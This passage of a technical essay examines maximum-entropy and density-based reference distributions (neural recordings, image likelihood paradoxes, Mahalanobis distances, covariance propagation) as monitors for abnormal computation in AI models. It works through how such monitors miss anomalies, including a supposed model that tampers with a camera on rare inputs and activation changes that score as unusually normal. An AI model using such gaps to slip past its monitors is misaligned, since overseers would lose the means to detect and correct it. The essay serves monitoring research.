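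### Why small groups fit so well

In small groups, the total correlation grew roughly as the square of the number of cells, while the entropy of independent cells grows only linearly. Schneidman and colleagues extrapolated the two curves to where they would meet, at about 200 cells, and inferred that groups of that size must be very strongly ordered.

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, argued that such small groups say almost nothing about large ones. Let $N$ be the number of cells and $r$ the average probability that a cell fires in a given window. When $Nr$ is well below 1, the relative entropies from the true distribution to the two models are approximately

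$$D_{\text{ind}} \approx g_{\text{ind}}\,N(N-1)\,r^2, \qquad D_{\text{pair}} \approx g_{\text{pair}}\,N(N-1)(N-2)\,r^3$$

The factors $g$ depend on the correlations but not on $N$ or $r$. The first expression counts pairs of cells, since the independent model first goes wrong when two cells fire together. The pairwise model has the pairs right, so it first goes wrong with triples. The share of the correlation that it misses is the ratio of the two:

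$$\frac{D_{\text{pair}}}{D_{\text{ind}}} \approx \frac{g_{\text{pair}}}{g_{\text{ind}}}(N-2)\,r$$

If firing is rare enough, this is close to zero whatever the true distribution is. The pairwise model fits because three neurons rarely fire together, so errors in predicting those triples have little effect.

Roudi and colleagues put $Nr$, the average number of cells firing per window, at about 0.35 for the retinal data. If ten independent cells each fire in 3.5% of windows, two or more fire together in 4.6% of windows, but three or more in only 0.4%. With 100 such cells, three or more fire together in 68% of windows. Roudi and colleagues place the crossover at $N = 1/r$, which is about 29 cells here. A fit has to be tested well beyond that point to provide much evidence about large groups, and most of the studies they reviewed were below it.

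Experimenters can always improve the fit by using shorter windows, which make $r$ smaller. But neighbouring windows then become strongly correlated, and the model does not include correlations across time.

This doesn't make the 90% figure wrong for groups of ten, or prove that pairwise models must fail in large groups. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) found that they approximate some strongly coupled random networks surprisingly well. Researchers had to record more neurons to find out whether pairwise models work for large groups.

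### Larger groups of neurons

In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) modelled up to 120 retinal cells. They found that pairwise constraints weren't enough for groups of about 40 cells or more, so they added constraints on how often any given number of cells fires at once.

The clearest test of scaling comes from the rat cortex. In *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024) measured the same share of correlation as Schneidman and colleagues. It was close to 1 in the smallest groups, fell to about 0.2 at around 40 neurons, and stayed roughly level up to 100.

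The size of this fall is uncertain. The measured entropy of the real activity stopped rising at about 40 neurons, although true entropy should keep growing as neurons are added. This suggests two hours of recording couldn't sample all the patterns. Underestimating the entropy inflates the total correlation, which makes the pairwise share look too small. Olsen and colleagues report that the limited data didn't substantially affect their results, and the decline had already begun in groups of up to 20 neurons, where sampling is a smaller problem.

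Recent studies of moderately sized groups of neurons support the same conclusion. Hegade (2026), in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes*, added constraints on triples to models of salamander and marmoset retinas. The constraints improved the average score on held-out data by 0.002 to 0.003 nats per window in groups of eight, and by about 0.03 in groups of 20. Morales, Marchal and Shimazaki (2026), in *Curved geometry of collective neural activity across the mouse brain*, examined 2,271 groups of 30 neurons from 39 regions. In 87% of the groups, triples fired together less often overall than the pairwise model predicted, and the shortfall was statistically significant in 61%.

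That error would matter to a monitor, because a reference that overestimates synchrony gives too low a surprise score to an abnormal burst of it. In an extreme case, *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* (Rostami, Porta Mana and colleagues, 2017) found evidence that pairwise models fitted to real recordings can have a second probability peak at which 90% of the neurons fire within a few milliseconds. Real neurons don't do this, but a monitor using such a model as its reference would score it as fairly normal.

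Computation also limits how many cells can be modelled. Finding $Z$ exactly requires adding up all $2^N$ patterns, which Hegade could do for up to about 22 cells. Sampling methods typically reach about 100, according to *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (Carcamo and Lynn, 2026). Carcamo and Lynn modelled 146 recordings of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 neurons using only two constraints, the average activity and the overall strength of correlation. Recordings with very different activity had nearly the same multipliers, so a small error in the multipliers can greatly change the predicted activity. A reference of this kind would therefore need very precise fitting.

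Another approach keeps only the most useful correlations. *Minimax entropy* (2025) selects those that give the smallest relative entropy from the data to the model, the same standard used in the traffic detector. About 10,000 neurons form 50 million pairs, and the method keeps about 10,000 of those pairs, in a network without loops so that exact calculation is possible. This lowers the entropy by 9% compared with independent neurons. That figure isn't comparable with the 90% for groups of ten, because nobody knows the true entropy of 10,000 neurons.

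### From packets and neurons to activations

The comparison below is a worked example, not a published result. It sets the two trials beside a layer of 1,000 units, with each unit recorded only as on or off:

| | Traffic | Ten retinal cells | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 2,348 | 1,024 | about $10^{301}$ |
| Constraints | 362 | 55 | 500,500 for means and pairs |
| Normal observations | about 60 million or more | about 180,000 | size of the trusted set |
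| New observations per decision | about a million | no decisions | one input |

The first two references could be checked against the real frequency of nearly every state, which is impossible in practice for the third. A researcher can test the third on particular averages or on small groups of units, but Roudi's argument shows that a small group may reveal little. If each unit is on half the time, the crossover comes at two units. A good fit then isn't guaranteed even for three units, so finding one would at least be informative about the group tested. If the units are on only 0.1% of the time, a group of ten will almost certainly fit well, so a good fit will be very weak evidence about the whole layer.

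Real activations are continuous, so a researcher can model them with a Gaussian. Its normalizing factor has a simple formula, so fitting it to thousands of activations doesn't require summing over patterns or running a sampler. This removes the limit of 100 or so, but there is still reason to doubt pairwise models of large groups, because the Gaussian also leaves out every relationship that needs three or more units.

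Gu and colleagues also knew roughly what they were looking for. Scans and floods send many packets to particular ports, so classifying packets by port made sense, and an attack usually lasted long enough to fill most of a minute. A model might tamper with a camera on only one input in a million. A monitor that required a sustained change, as the traffic detector did, would miss this, and one that scored inputs individually would lose the advantage of comparing whole distributions.

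An alarm about traffic also came with a protocol and a range of ports, so the operator knew where to look. Even then, Gu and colleagues couldn't always identify the traffic. A large Mahalanobis distance over 1,000 activations doesn't show where to look, so the operator would still have to find out which computation had changed.

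## Image models that rate the wrong pictures as normal

The work on retinas measured how closely a reference fits normal data, but a closer fit doesn't always make a better detector. Many machine learning researchers assumed for years that it did for images, until they found models that fit their training pictures well but gave lower surprise scores to pictures of something else.

### House numbers and animal photographs

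The best-known demonstration is *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). It studies generative models, which learn a probability density over images from a training collection. Its main model, Glow, is a normalizing flow, which passes an image through an invertible function whose output should follow a standard Gaussian. This gives an exact density for every image. Researchers call this density the image's likelihood, so a high likelihood means a low surprise score.

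They trained one Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and scored photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. They trained another on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and scored handwritten digits (MNIST). The scores below are in bits per dimension, which is the surprise score in bits divided by the number of pixel values:

| Training collection | New images from the same collection | Images from the other collection |
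|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (digits) |

Over the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the average house number scored about 3,300 bits lower in total than the average new picture of an animal or vehicle. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal, as did an average of five Glows. Images of a single flat colour scored lowest, at 0.59 bits per pixel value. A Glow trained on house numbers didn't show the reversal, since it didn't give animals and vehicles lower scores than house numbers.

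Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, tested how well models trained on CIFAR-10 detect images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.063 for a flow and 0.064 for a diffusion model, while guessing would give 0.5. Reversing the detector's scores would correct these results, but it would lower the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.013 for a flow trained on house numbers and used to detect CIFAR-10 images.

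### Why the scores came out backwards

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the variance of SVHN's house-number pictures is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. If the density is highest near the middle of the data, a less varied collection will get lower anomaly scores (higher likelihoods). As a check, the team moved the pixel values of both collections towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose.

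A Gaussian MaxEnt reference behaves the same way. If anomalies have the reference's mean but half its variance in every direction, their squared Mahalanobis distance averages $n/2$, compared with $n$ for normal inputs.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explained the reversal with an identity. If inputs follow $q$ and the reference is $r$, the average surprise score is

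$$H(q) + D(q\,\|\,r)$$

The relative entropy is large when $q$ is very different from $r$, as a detector needs, but a low entropy of $q$ can outweigh it. Suppose $r$ is a one-dimensional Gaussian and $q$ is a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The entropy of $q$ is 0.69 nats lower than that of $r$, and the relative entropy adds back only 0.32 nats. The traffic detector avoided this problem by computing the relative entropy directly.

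Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed these errors to the simplicity of the images and corrected each score with an estimate of the image's complexity. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) adds that normalizing flows learn mostly how neighbouring pixels are related and very little about what a picture shows.

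Others think the models are wrong about the anomalies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the true CIFAR-10 distribution should have zero density at house numbers, because nobody would draw one from it. They also show that the error could be small. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 possible anomalies. If a model moves 1% of its probability to the anomalies, each becomes more likely than any normal image, yet the average score of normal images rises by only 0.01 nats. With 100 possible anomalies, moving 0.01% is enough.

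Kamkari and colleagues object that flows also give lower likelihoods to their own generated images than to anomalies. This is the most relevant result for a reference distribution, because a model is by definition an exact description of the images it generates. They explain the reversal by pointing out that simple images vary in fewer independent ways. A model can put a very high density on such a thin set of images and still give the set almost no probability, just as a tall, narrow spike can have a tiny area. Their detector therefore accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the estimated number of ways it can vary is also high. Here are its AUROCs for flows, beside those of the plain surprise score and the complexity correction:

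| Trained on | Anomalies | Surprise score | Complexity correction | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.987 |

The complexity correction makes the last case considerably worse, and neither method does well on faces.

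*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds random noise to each image before scoring it, using more noise for images that a separate network finds less similar to the training set. This puts the scores in the right order on ten pairs of image collections. But the method works about as well when the flow receives only the noise, which suggests that the similarity measure detects the unusual images and the flow mostly measures the noise.

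The reversal may be less of a danger outside images, judging by the title of another paper, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026). Activations are neither images nor ordinary tables, so it's hard to predict which they will resemble.

### A Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions

A low surprise score can be a warning sign even when the reference is perfect. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, a common width in language models, that exactly follow a Gaussian. After a linear change of coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2$ is the sum of 4,096 independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8{,}192}$, or about 90. Nearly all normal inputs score between 3,800 and 4,400.

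An input exactly at the mean has $d^2 = 0$. Its surprise score is the lowest possible, about 2,048 nats below average, but its $d^2$ is 45 standard deviations below the usual value. The probability that a normal input's $d^2$ is even as low as half the usual value is less than $10^{-171}$.

The density is highest at the mean, but very little volume lies near it. The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ from the mean grows as $r^{4095}$, while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$. Their product peaks at about $r = 64$, and almost all of the probability lies within two or three units of that distance. Information theorists call such a region the distribution's typical set.

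Suppose an abnormal computation fixes 400 of the 4,096 independent directions at their averages and doesn't affect the rest. Then $d^2$ averages 3,696, more than four standard deviations below normal. A detector that flags only high scores would rate inputs that trigger this computation as unusually normal.

### Flagging scores that are too low

The obvious remedy is to flag scores that are too far from average in either direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built such a test for batches of $M$ images. It flags a batch if

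$$\Big|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\ln p(x_m) - \hat H\Big| > \epsilon$$

where $\hat H$ is the average surprise score on the training set. They chose $\epsilon$ by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out normal images, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten. For digits and clothing, it flagged 14% of batches of two and every batch of ten. These are good results for batches, but a monitor that has to classify a single input can't use averaging to remove the overlap between normal and abnormal scores.

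The test missed some anomalies even in large batches. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the scores of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value as those of new faces, so no threshold on the average score could separate them. Another model, trained on clothing, had the same problem with pictures of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25.

The proof about average scores in the section on Wolf's dice predicts failures of this kind for anomalies that satisfy the constraints of a MaxEnt reference. Anomalies that violate the constraints may also be missed. In the 4,096-dimensional example, suppose 100 directions go inactive while the variance of another 100 doubles. The average of $d^2$ is still 4,096, and its standard deviation rises only from about 90 to 93. Both the one-sided and the two-sided detector would miss this change, although checking each direction separately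 would easily reveal it.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, any test that reduces a single input to one number does no better than chance against some set of anomalies, even if it uses the true distribution of normal inputs. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. For example, if each digit in a long sequence of ones and zeros is a one with probability 75%, the most probable sequence is all ones, but it isn't typical, because typical sequences are about three-quarters ones. Swapping one typical sequence for the sequence of all ones gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so neither size nor probability gives a reason to flag all ones.

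This is a fair objection to defining "normal" as typicality. It is weaker if a researcher suspects that abnormal computation might switch off part of a layer, because they then have a reason to flag low scores in particular.

### A change of coordinates can reorder the scores

Typicality tests change how the detector uses the density, but they still depend on it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density can reliably identify anomalies. They argue that an invertible change of coordinates, which loses no information, shouldn't change which inputs are anomalous. But it can change their density scores, because density falls where the new coordinates stretch the space and rises where they compress it.

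Let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. If someone records $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes

$$p(y) = p(x)\,\Big|\frac{dx}{dy}\Big| = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}} = \frac{1}{2x}$$

Recording $\sqrt{x}$ gives a density of $2\sqrt{x}$, which rises with $x$ instead of falling. Three observations then get these surprise scores in nats, which can be negative because a density can exceed 1:

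| $x$ | Recorded as $x$ | Recorded as $x^2$ | Recorded as $\sqrt{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −1.61 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.64 |

A detector that flags the 5% of observations with the lowest density flags every $x$ above 0.95 if it uses $x^2$, and every $x$ below 0.05 if it uses $\sqrt{x}$. Both versions have a perfect reference distribution and a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, so we can't tell which is right by setting the threshold on held-out data.

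Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Stretching a single coordinate can give the points nearly any density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution the same. A standard Gaussian stays a standard Gaussian, so learning a representation with a familiar distribution doesn't solve the problem. Testing for typicality doesn't either, since some choice of coordinates always makes the distribution uniform and every point equally typical.

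Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density keeps zero density in any coordinates, so points truly outside the distribution can't move up the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh point out that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to a Gaussian reference, because its density is never zero.

This reordering happens in Glow, which computes an image's density by multiplying the Gaussian density of the transformed image by a factor for how much the transformation stretches the space. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the Gaussian factor alone made house numbers slightly less likely than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, and that the stretching factor reversed the order. However, a version of Glow with the same stretching for every image still assigned house numbers a higher density, so the choice of coordinates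 isn't the whole explanation.

### The background measure

Critics of MaxEnt raised a version of this objection long before normalizing flows existed. On a continuous space, MaxEnt needs a starting distribution, and the constraints don't determine which coordinates it should be flat in.

Jaynes's answer was to start with a finite set of points and let them become denser. If their density approaches a function $m(x)$, the quantity to maximize becomes

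$$-\int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

which is minus the relative entropy from $p$ to $m$. A change of coordinates multiplies $p$ and $m$ by the same factor, so the result no longer depends on the coordinates. In the example above, if $m$ is flat over $x$, it becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$ over $y$, and the ratio $p/m$ is 1 in both.

Jaynes proposed choosing the background measure $m$ from the problem's symmetries, meaning changes that leave the problem the same. If moving the origin makes no difference, $m$ must be flat. If changing the unit of a positive quantity makes no difference, $m$ must be proportional to $1/x$, which is flat over the logarithm of $x$. This works well for problems with enough symmetry, but someone must know the symmetries as well as the constraints.

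A detector needs a background for a different reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is an anomaly depend on the ratio of its density among anomalies to its density among normal inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that changing coordinates can change the normal density but not this ratio. Ranking inputs by the normal density alone therefore amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the researcher uses.

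The same paper gives a simple case in which the true distribution makes a poor reference. Normal values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring values by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A reference centred far below zero fits the normal values very badly, but it ranks higher values as more suspicious. This order suits these anomalies and raises the AUROC to about 0.92.

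Le Lan and Dinh recommend choosing the background distribution openly and scoring inputs by a ratio. The choice of background greatly affects how well this works. In the house number test, Kamkari and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.835 with the complexity correction, which Serrà and colleagues interpret as a ratio, but only 0.299 with a ratio that used a second model as its background.

The background measure in MaxEnt describes what a researcher assumes about normal activations before applying the constraints, while the background in a ratio describes what they expect anomalies to look like. There is no reason for the two to be the same function. A researcher who uses a flat density for both makes two assumptions, and the one about anomalies is hard to defend when nobody has described them.

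### Coordinates for activations

Jaynes's method gives some support to a flat measure over activations. The argument here applies his method and is not a published result. Suppose the next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix and adding a constant. Then any fixed vector can be added to the activations without changing the network's outputs, as long as the constant is adjusted to compensate. If the background measure must stay the same under every such shift, it has to be flat.

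This works less well after a step that sets negative values to zero, because the activations then have a natural boundary that a shift would move. One could also preserve the outputs by passing the activations through an invertible nonlinear function and undoing it in the next layer. The only grounds for excluding this are that people don't normally build networks that way. The finite set of numbers that computers use to store activations doesn't solve the problem either. The usual floating-point format has as many numbers between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, so treating them as Jaynes's points would make $m$ roughly proportional to $1/|x|$.

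The most obvious coordinates are the individual neurons, but a researcher can record a neuron before or after its nonlinear step. Suppose its value $z$ is a standard Gaussian before the step, and the step is $\ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth and invertible relative of setting negative values to zero. A Gaussian reference fitted at each stage gives these squared distances:

| Value before the step | $d^2$ before | Value after the step | $d^2$ after |
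|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 16 | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.05 | 18.5 |

The first input is more suspicious than the second before the step and less suspicious after it. Both references have the correct mean and variance.

Linear changes don't cause this problem. If $z = Ax + b$ for an invertible matrix $A$, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^T$, and

$$(z-\mu_z)^T(A\Sigma A^T)^{-1}(z-\mu_z) = (x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

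so the Mahalanobis distance stays the same. Whitened directions are a linear change of this kind, chosen so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. With a full covariance matrix, it therefore makes no difference whether a researcher uses neurons or whitened directions. It does make a difference if the researcher keeps only the variances, as in the earlier example with two correlated neurons, or keeps only some of the directions.

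Because it whitens the data, the Mahalanobis distance gives every direction equal weight, including those in which the data barely vary and which may have nothing to do with the anomaly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that this can hurt detection. The reference was a Gaussian for each class of image, fitted to the internal features of ResNet-50, an image classifier. As the researchers moved the measured covariances towards the identity matrix, which ignores correlations and differences in variance, the reference fitted normal images less well but detected anomalies better at every step.

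They also improved detection by keeping only the 32 directions that best separated normal images from one set of anomalies. But this made the detector worse at finding other sets, such as textures, so a researcher who doesn't know the anomaly in advance can't choose the directions this way. No choice of directions will help if the network doesn't represent the difference. In a small classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, dogs had nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of just 0.537.

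Researchers have also tried learned features, which a second network extracts from the activations, as inputs to detectors for language models. If the extraction is nonlinear, a Gaussian over the features is a different reference from a Gaussian over the neurons and may rank inputs differently. Features that correspond to recognizable concepts make an alarm easier to interpret, but they don't determine the scale on which to measure each concept. Le Lan and Dinh show that stretching the features one at a time can change how inputs rank by density, even when each feature corresponds to a single meaningful property and the irrelevant information is gone.

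## Filling in unknown correlations in a circuit

Unlike image models, which researchers fit to data, a derived reference distribution comes from a network's weights and needs default values for any quantities nobody has calculated. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an explicit method for supplying these values and justifies part of it by maximum entropy.

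### The presumption of independence

The approach starts from how mathematicians usually estimate the probability that two events both happen. If they have an estimate for each event but don't know how the two are related, they multiply the estimates. MaxEnt gives the same answer, as it did for the two neurons that are each on 70% of the time.

Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are primes that differ by two. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If whether $x$ is prime were independent of whether $x+2$ is prime, about one number in 190 would start a twin pair. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, largely because $x+2$ is always odd when $x$ is an odd prime. The same reasoning predicts just as many prime pairs $x$ and $x+1$, but there are none in this range because one of the two numbers is always even. An estimate that presumes independence is therefore provisional,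 and has to be revised when someone notices a relationship it ignores.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that reasons this way about circuits, and eventually about neural networks. It would estimate a circuit's average output from its structure, without sampling. Sampling is impractical for very rare outputs, since it takes about $2^{256}$ samples to tell a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$. It also doesn't explain the output, since it would give the same answer if someone had scrambled the circuit beyond understanding. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, places such arguments between interpretability and formal verification, because a machine could check them but they don't have to be certain.

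Samples change an estimate made under the presumption of independence surprisingly little, as an example in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* shows. Every number up to $2^{30}$ gets a value of $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. If someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and 600 of them are $+1$, a pollster would estimate the average at 0.2. Under the presumption of independence, each unchecked number still has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is $200/2^{30}$, or about 0.0000002. ARC's researchers want this resistance to samples because they don't want to assume that a model's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour, but it also means that a wrong default persists despite a lot of contrary evidence.

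### Mean and covariance propagation

Mean propagation is the crudest method for a circuit whose inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and whose gates each add or multiply two earlier values. It works through the gates in order and estimates only each gate's mean output. It adds the two means at an addition gate, which introduces no error, and multiplies them at a multiplication gate, which is correct only if the two values are uncorrelated. For example, when an input $z$ is multiplied by itself, mean propagation estimates the mean of $z^2$ as $0 \times 0 = 0$, but the true mean is 1.

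Logic circuits have the same problem. Christiano and colleagues describe a circuit with three random input bits, in which the last gate outputs 1 if two earlier gates disagree. Presuming independence throughout gives a probability of 30/64, or about 0.47, that the last gate outputs 1. The true probability is 0.25, which is lower because the two earlier gates share an input and so agree more often than independent gates would.

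Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of every value and the covariance of every pair. Write $\mu_i$ for a mean and $\sigma_{ij}$ for a covariance. When gate $k$ adds values $a$ and $b$, the means add, and so do the covariances with any earlier value. When it multiplies them, the rules are

$$\mu_k = \mu_a\mu_b + \sigma_{ab}$$

$$\sigma_{jk} = \sigma_{ja}\mu_b + \sigma_{jb}\mu_a$$

$$\sigma_{kk} = \sigma_{ab}^2 + 2\sigma_{ab}\mu_a\mu_b + \sigma_{aa}\sigma_{bb} + \sigma_{aa}\mu_b^2 + \sigma_{bb}\mu_a^2$$

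For example, a circuit might multiply $z_1 + z_2$ by $1 + z_2$. Mean propagation estimates the average as $0 \times 1 = 0$. Both factors contain $z_2$, so they have a covariance of 1. Covariance propagation adds this to the product of the means and gets the correct average of 1.

The first rule is exact, but the other two need an assumption. The covariance of a product with a third value depends on how all three values vary together, which pairwise covariances don't determine. Christiano and colleagues assume that the values are jointly Gaussian. Their simplest justification is that the Gaussian is the maximum entropy distribution for a given covariance matrix. They add that if the true distribution isn't Gaussian, it's unclear in which direction it would differ.

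This default has an awkward consequence, which a small example brings out. Suppose a circuit has to compute $z^4$, whose true average is 3. It can do so in two ways:

| Method | Estimate along the way | Estimated average of $z^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Square $z$, then square the result | $z^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2 | $1 \times 1 + 2 = 3$ |
| Multiply by $z$ three times | $z^3$ has mean 0 and covariance 1 with $z$ | $0 \times 0 + 1 = 1$ |

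The second method fails because the rule gives a covariance of 1 between $z^3$ and $z$, while the true value is 3. The rule treats $z$ and $z^2$ as jointly Gaussian, even though $z$ determines $z^2$. Shore and Johnson justified MaxEnt by requiring that different ways of solving a problem give the same answer, which they don't here. They disagree because covariance propagation makes a new Gaussian assumption at each multiplication and doesn't track how the values were computed.

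Tracking more than covariances corrects this example. A joint cumulant is the part of a group's average product that smaller groups don't account for. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For four variables with mean 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[WXYZ] = \sigma_{WX}\sigma_{YZ} + \sigma_{WY}\sigma_{XZ} + \sigma_{WZ}\sigma_{XY} + \kappa(W,X,Y,Z)$$

where $\kappa$ is the fourth-order cumulant. Cumulant propagation calculates cumulants up to some chosen order and sets the rest to zero. All of a Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second order are zero, so covariance propagation is the case where the researcher stops at order two. With third-order cumulants included, both ways of computing $z^4$ give 3.

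### A missing covariance

A circuit with a million values has about 500 billion covariances. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a sparse version of the method, which tracks only a chosen list of pairs and sets every other covariance to zero. Someone who thinks a particular relationship matters can add that pair to the list.

Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9, and so is that of $Y$ and $Z$, but nobody has calculated the covariance $c$ of $X$ and $Z$. Then

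$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\big] = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2c = -1.2 + 2c$$

Setting $c$ to zero gives $-1.2$, which is impossible because a square is never negative.

MaxEnt supplies a better value. The entropy of a Gaussian rises with the determinant of its covariance matrix, which in this case is

$$0.19^2 - (c - 0.81)^2$$

This is largest when $c = 0.81$, where the average square is 0.42. The value 0.81 is $0.9 \times 0.9$, the covariance that $X$ and $Z$ would have if they were related only through $Y$. MaxEnt adds no further connection between them because there is no constraint on their product.

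The determinant of a covariance matrix can't be negative, so $c$ must lie between 0.62 and 1. What the researcher already knows therefore rules out zero, even though zero looks like the cautious choice. MaxEnt is guaranteed to give a possible value, which here is in the middle of the range, but that value may not be accurate. The true value could be anywhere in the range, which would put the average square between 0.04 and 0.8.

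The following application to anomaly detection is a worked example, not a published result. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are three activations, and a monitor scores two inputs by squared Mahalanobis distance:

| Activations | $d^2$ with $c = 0$ | $d^2$ with $c = 0.81$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| 1, −1, 1 | −10.6 | 39 |

The second input should raise an alarm because $Y$ has the opposite sign from two activations that normally rise and fall with it, and it does raise one under the MaxEnt covariance. Setting the covariance to zero instead gives this input a negative squared distance, so a monitor that flags high scores would wrongly rank it as more normal than the first.

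The problem gets worse in longer chains. For five variables with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 between neighbours, setting the other covariances to zero gives the alternating sum $y_1 - y_2 + y_3 - y_4 + y_5$ an impossible variance of $-2.2$. MaxEnt instead sets the covariances to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 for variables two, three and four steps apart, which gives the sum a variance of about 1.06. Christiano and colleagues can do this calculation quickly when the known covariances form a chain or a tree, but they didn't know how to extend the fast method to other patterns.

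### When no maximum entropy distribution exists

A researcher with enough computing power can track every covariance, so that none are missing. With higher cumulants, there may be no MaxEnt distribution to use for filling in the missing values.

Suppose $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1, its third and fifth cumulants are zero, and its fourth cumulant is 100. For such a variable the fourth cumulant is $\mathbb{E}[X^4] - 3$, so $\mathbb{E}[X^4]$ is 103, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. If the sixth cumulant is unknown, cumulant propagation sets it to zero, which makes $\mathbb{E}[X^6]$ equal to 1,515. Then

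$$\mathbb{E}\big[(100X - X^3)^2\big] = 10{,}000 - 200(103) + 1{,}515 = -9{,}085$$

This is another impossible square. Christiano and colleagues print $-8{,}485$ because they use 100 instead of 103 for the fourth moment, but the error doesn't affect their argument.

MaxEnt can't repair this one. If a MaxEnt distribution $p$ existed, its density would be the exponential of a polynomial in $x$. The polynomial can't end in a fifth power, since the density would then grow without limit on one side. It must therefore end in a term $-\lambda x^4$, and $\lambda$ can't be negative for the same reason. If $\lambda$ is zero, $p$ is a Gaussian and its fourth moment is 3. If $\lambda$ is positive, compare $p$ with the Gaussian $g$ that has the same mean and variance. The two agree on the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, so those terms cancel, leaving

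$$D(p\,\|\,g) + D(g\,\|\,p) = \lambda\big(3 - \mathbb{E}_p[X^4]\big)$$

The left-hand side is positive, so the fourth moment of $p$ must be less than 3. No choice of $\lambda$ gives 103.

Many distributions do satisfy the constraints, but none of them has the greatest entropy. To get more and more entropy, one can make $X$ almost exactly Gaussian and put a tiny share of the probability in two narrow bumps, one far out on each side. The bumps supply the large fourth moment:

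| Share of probability in the bumps | Position of the bumps | Entropy in nats | Sixth moment, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | ±32 | 1.367 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | ±100 | 1.414 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | ±316 | 1.418 | 10 million |

The entropy approaches the Gaussian's 1.419 but never reaches it, while the sixth moment, which the researcher wanted to predict, grows without limit. Christiano and colleagues conclude that this can't be the basis of a reasonable algorithm.

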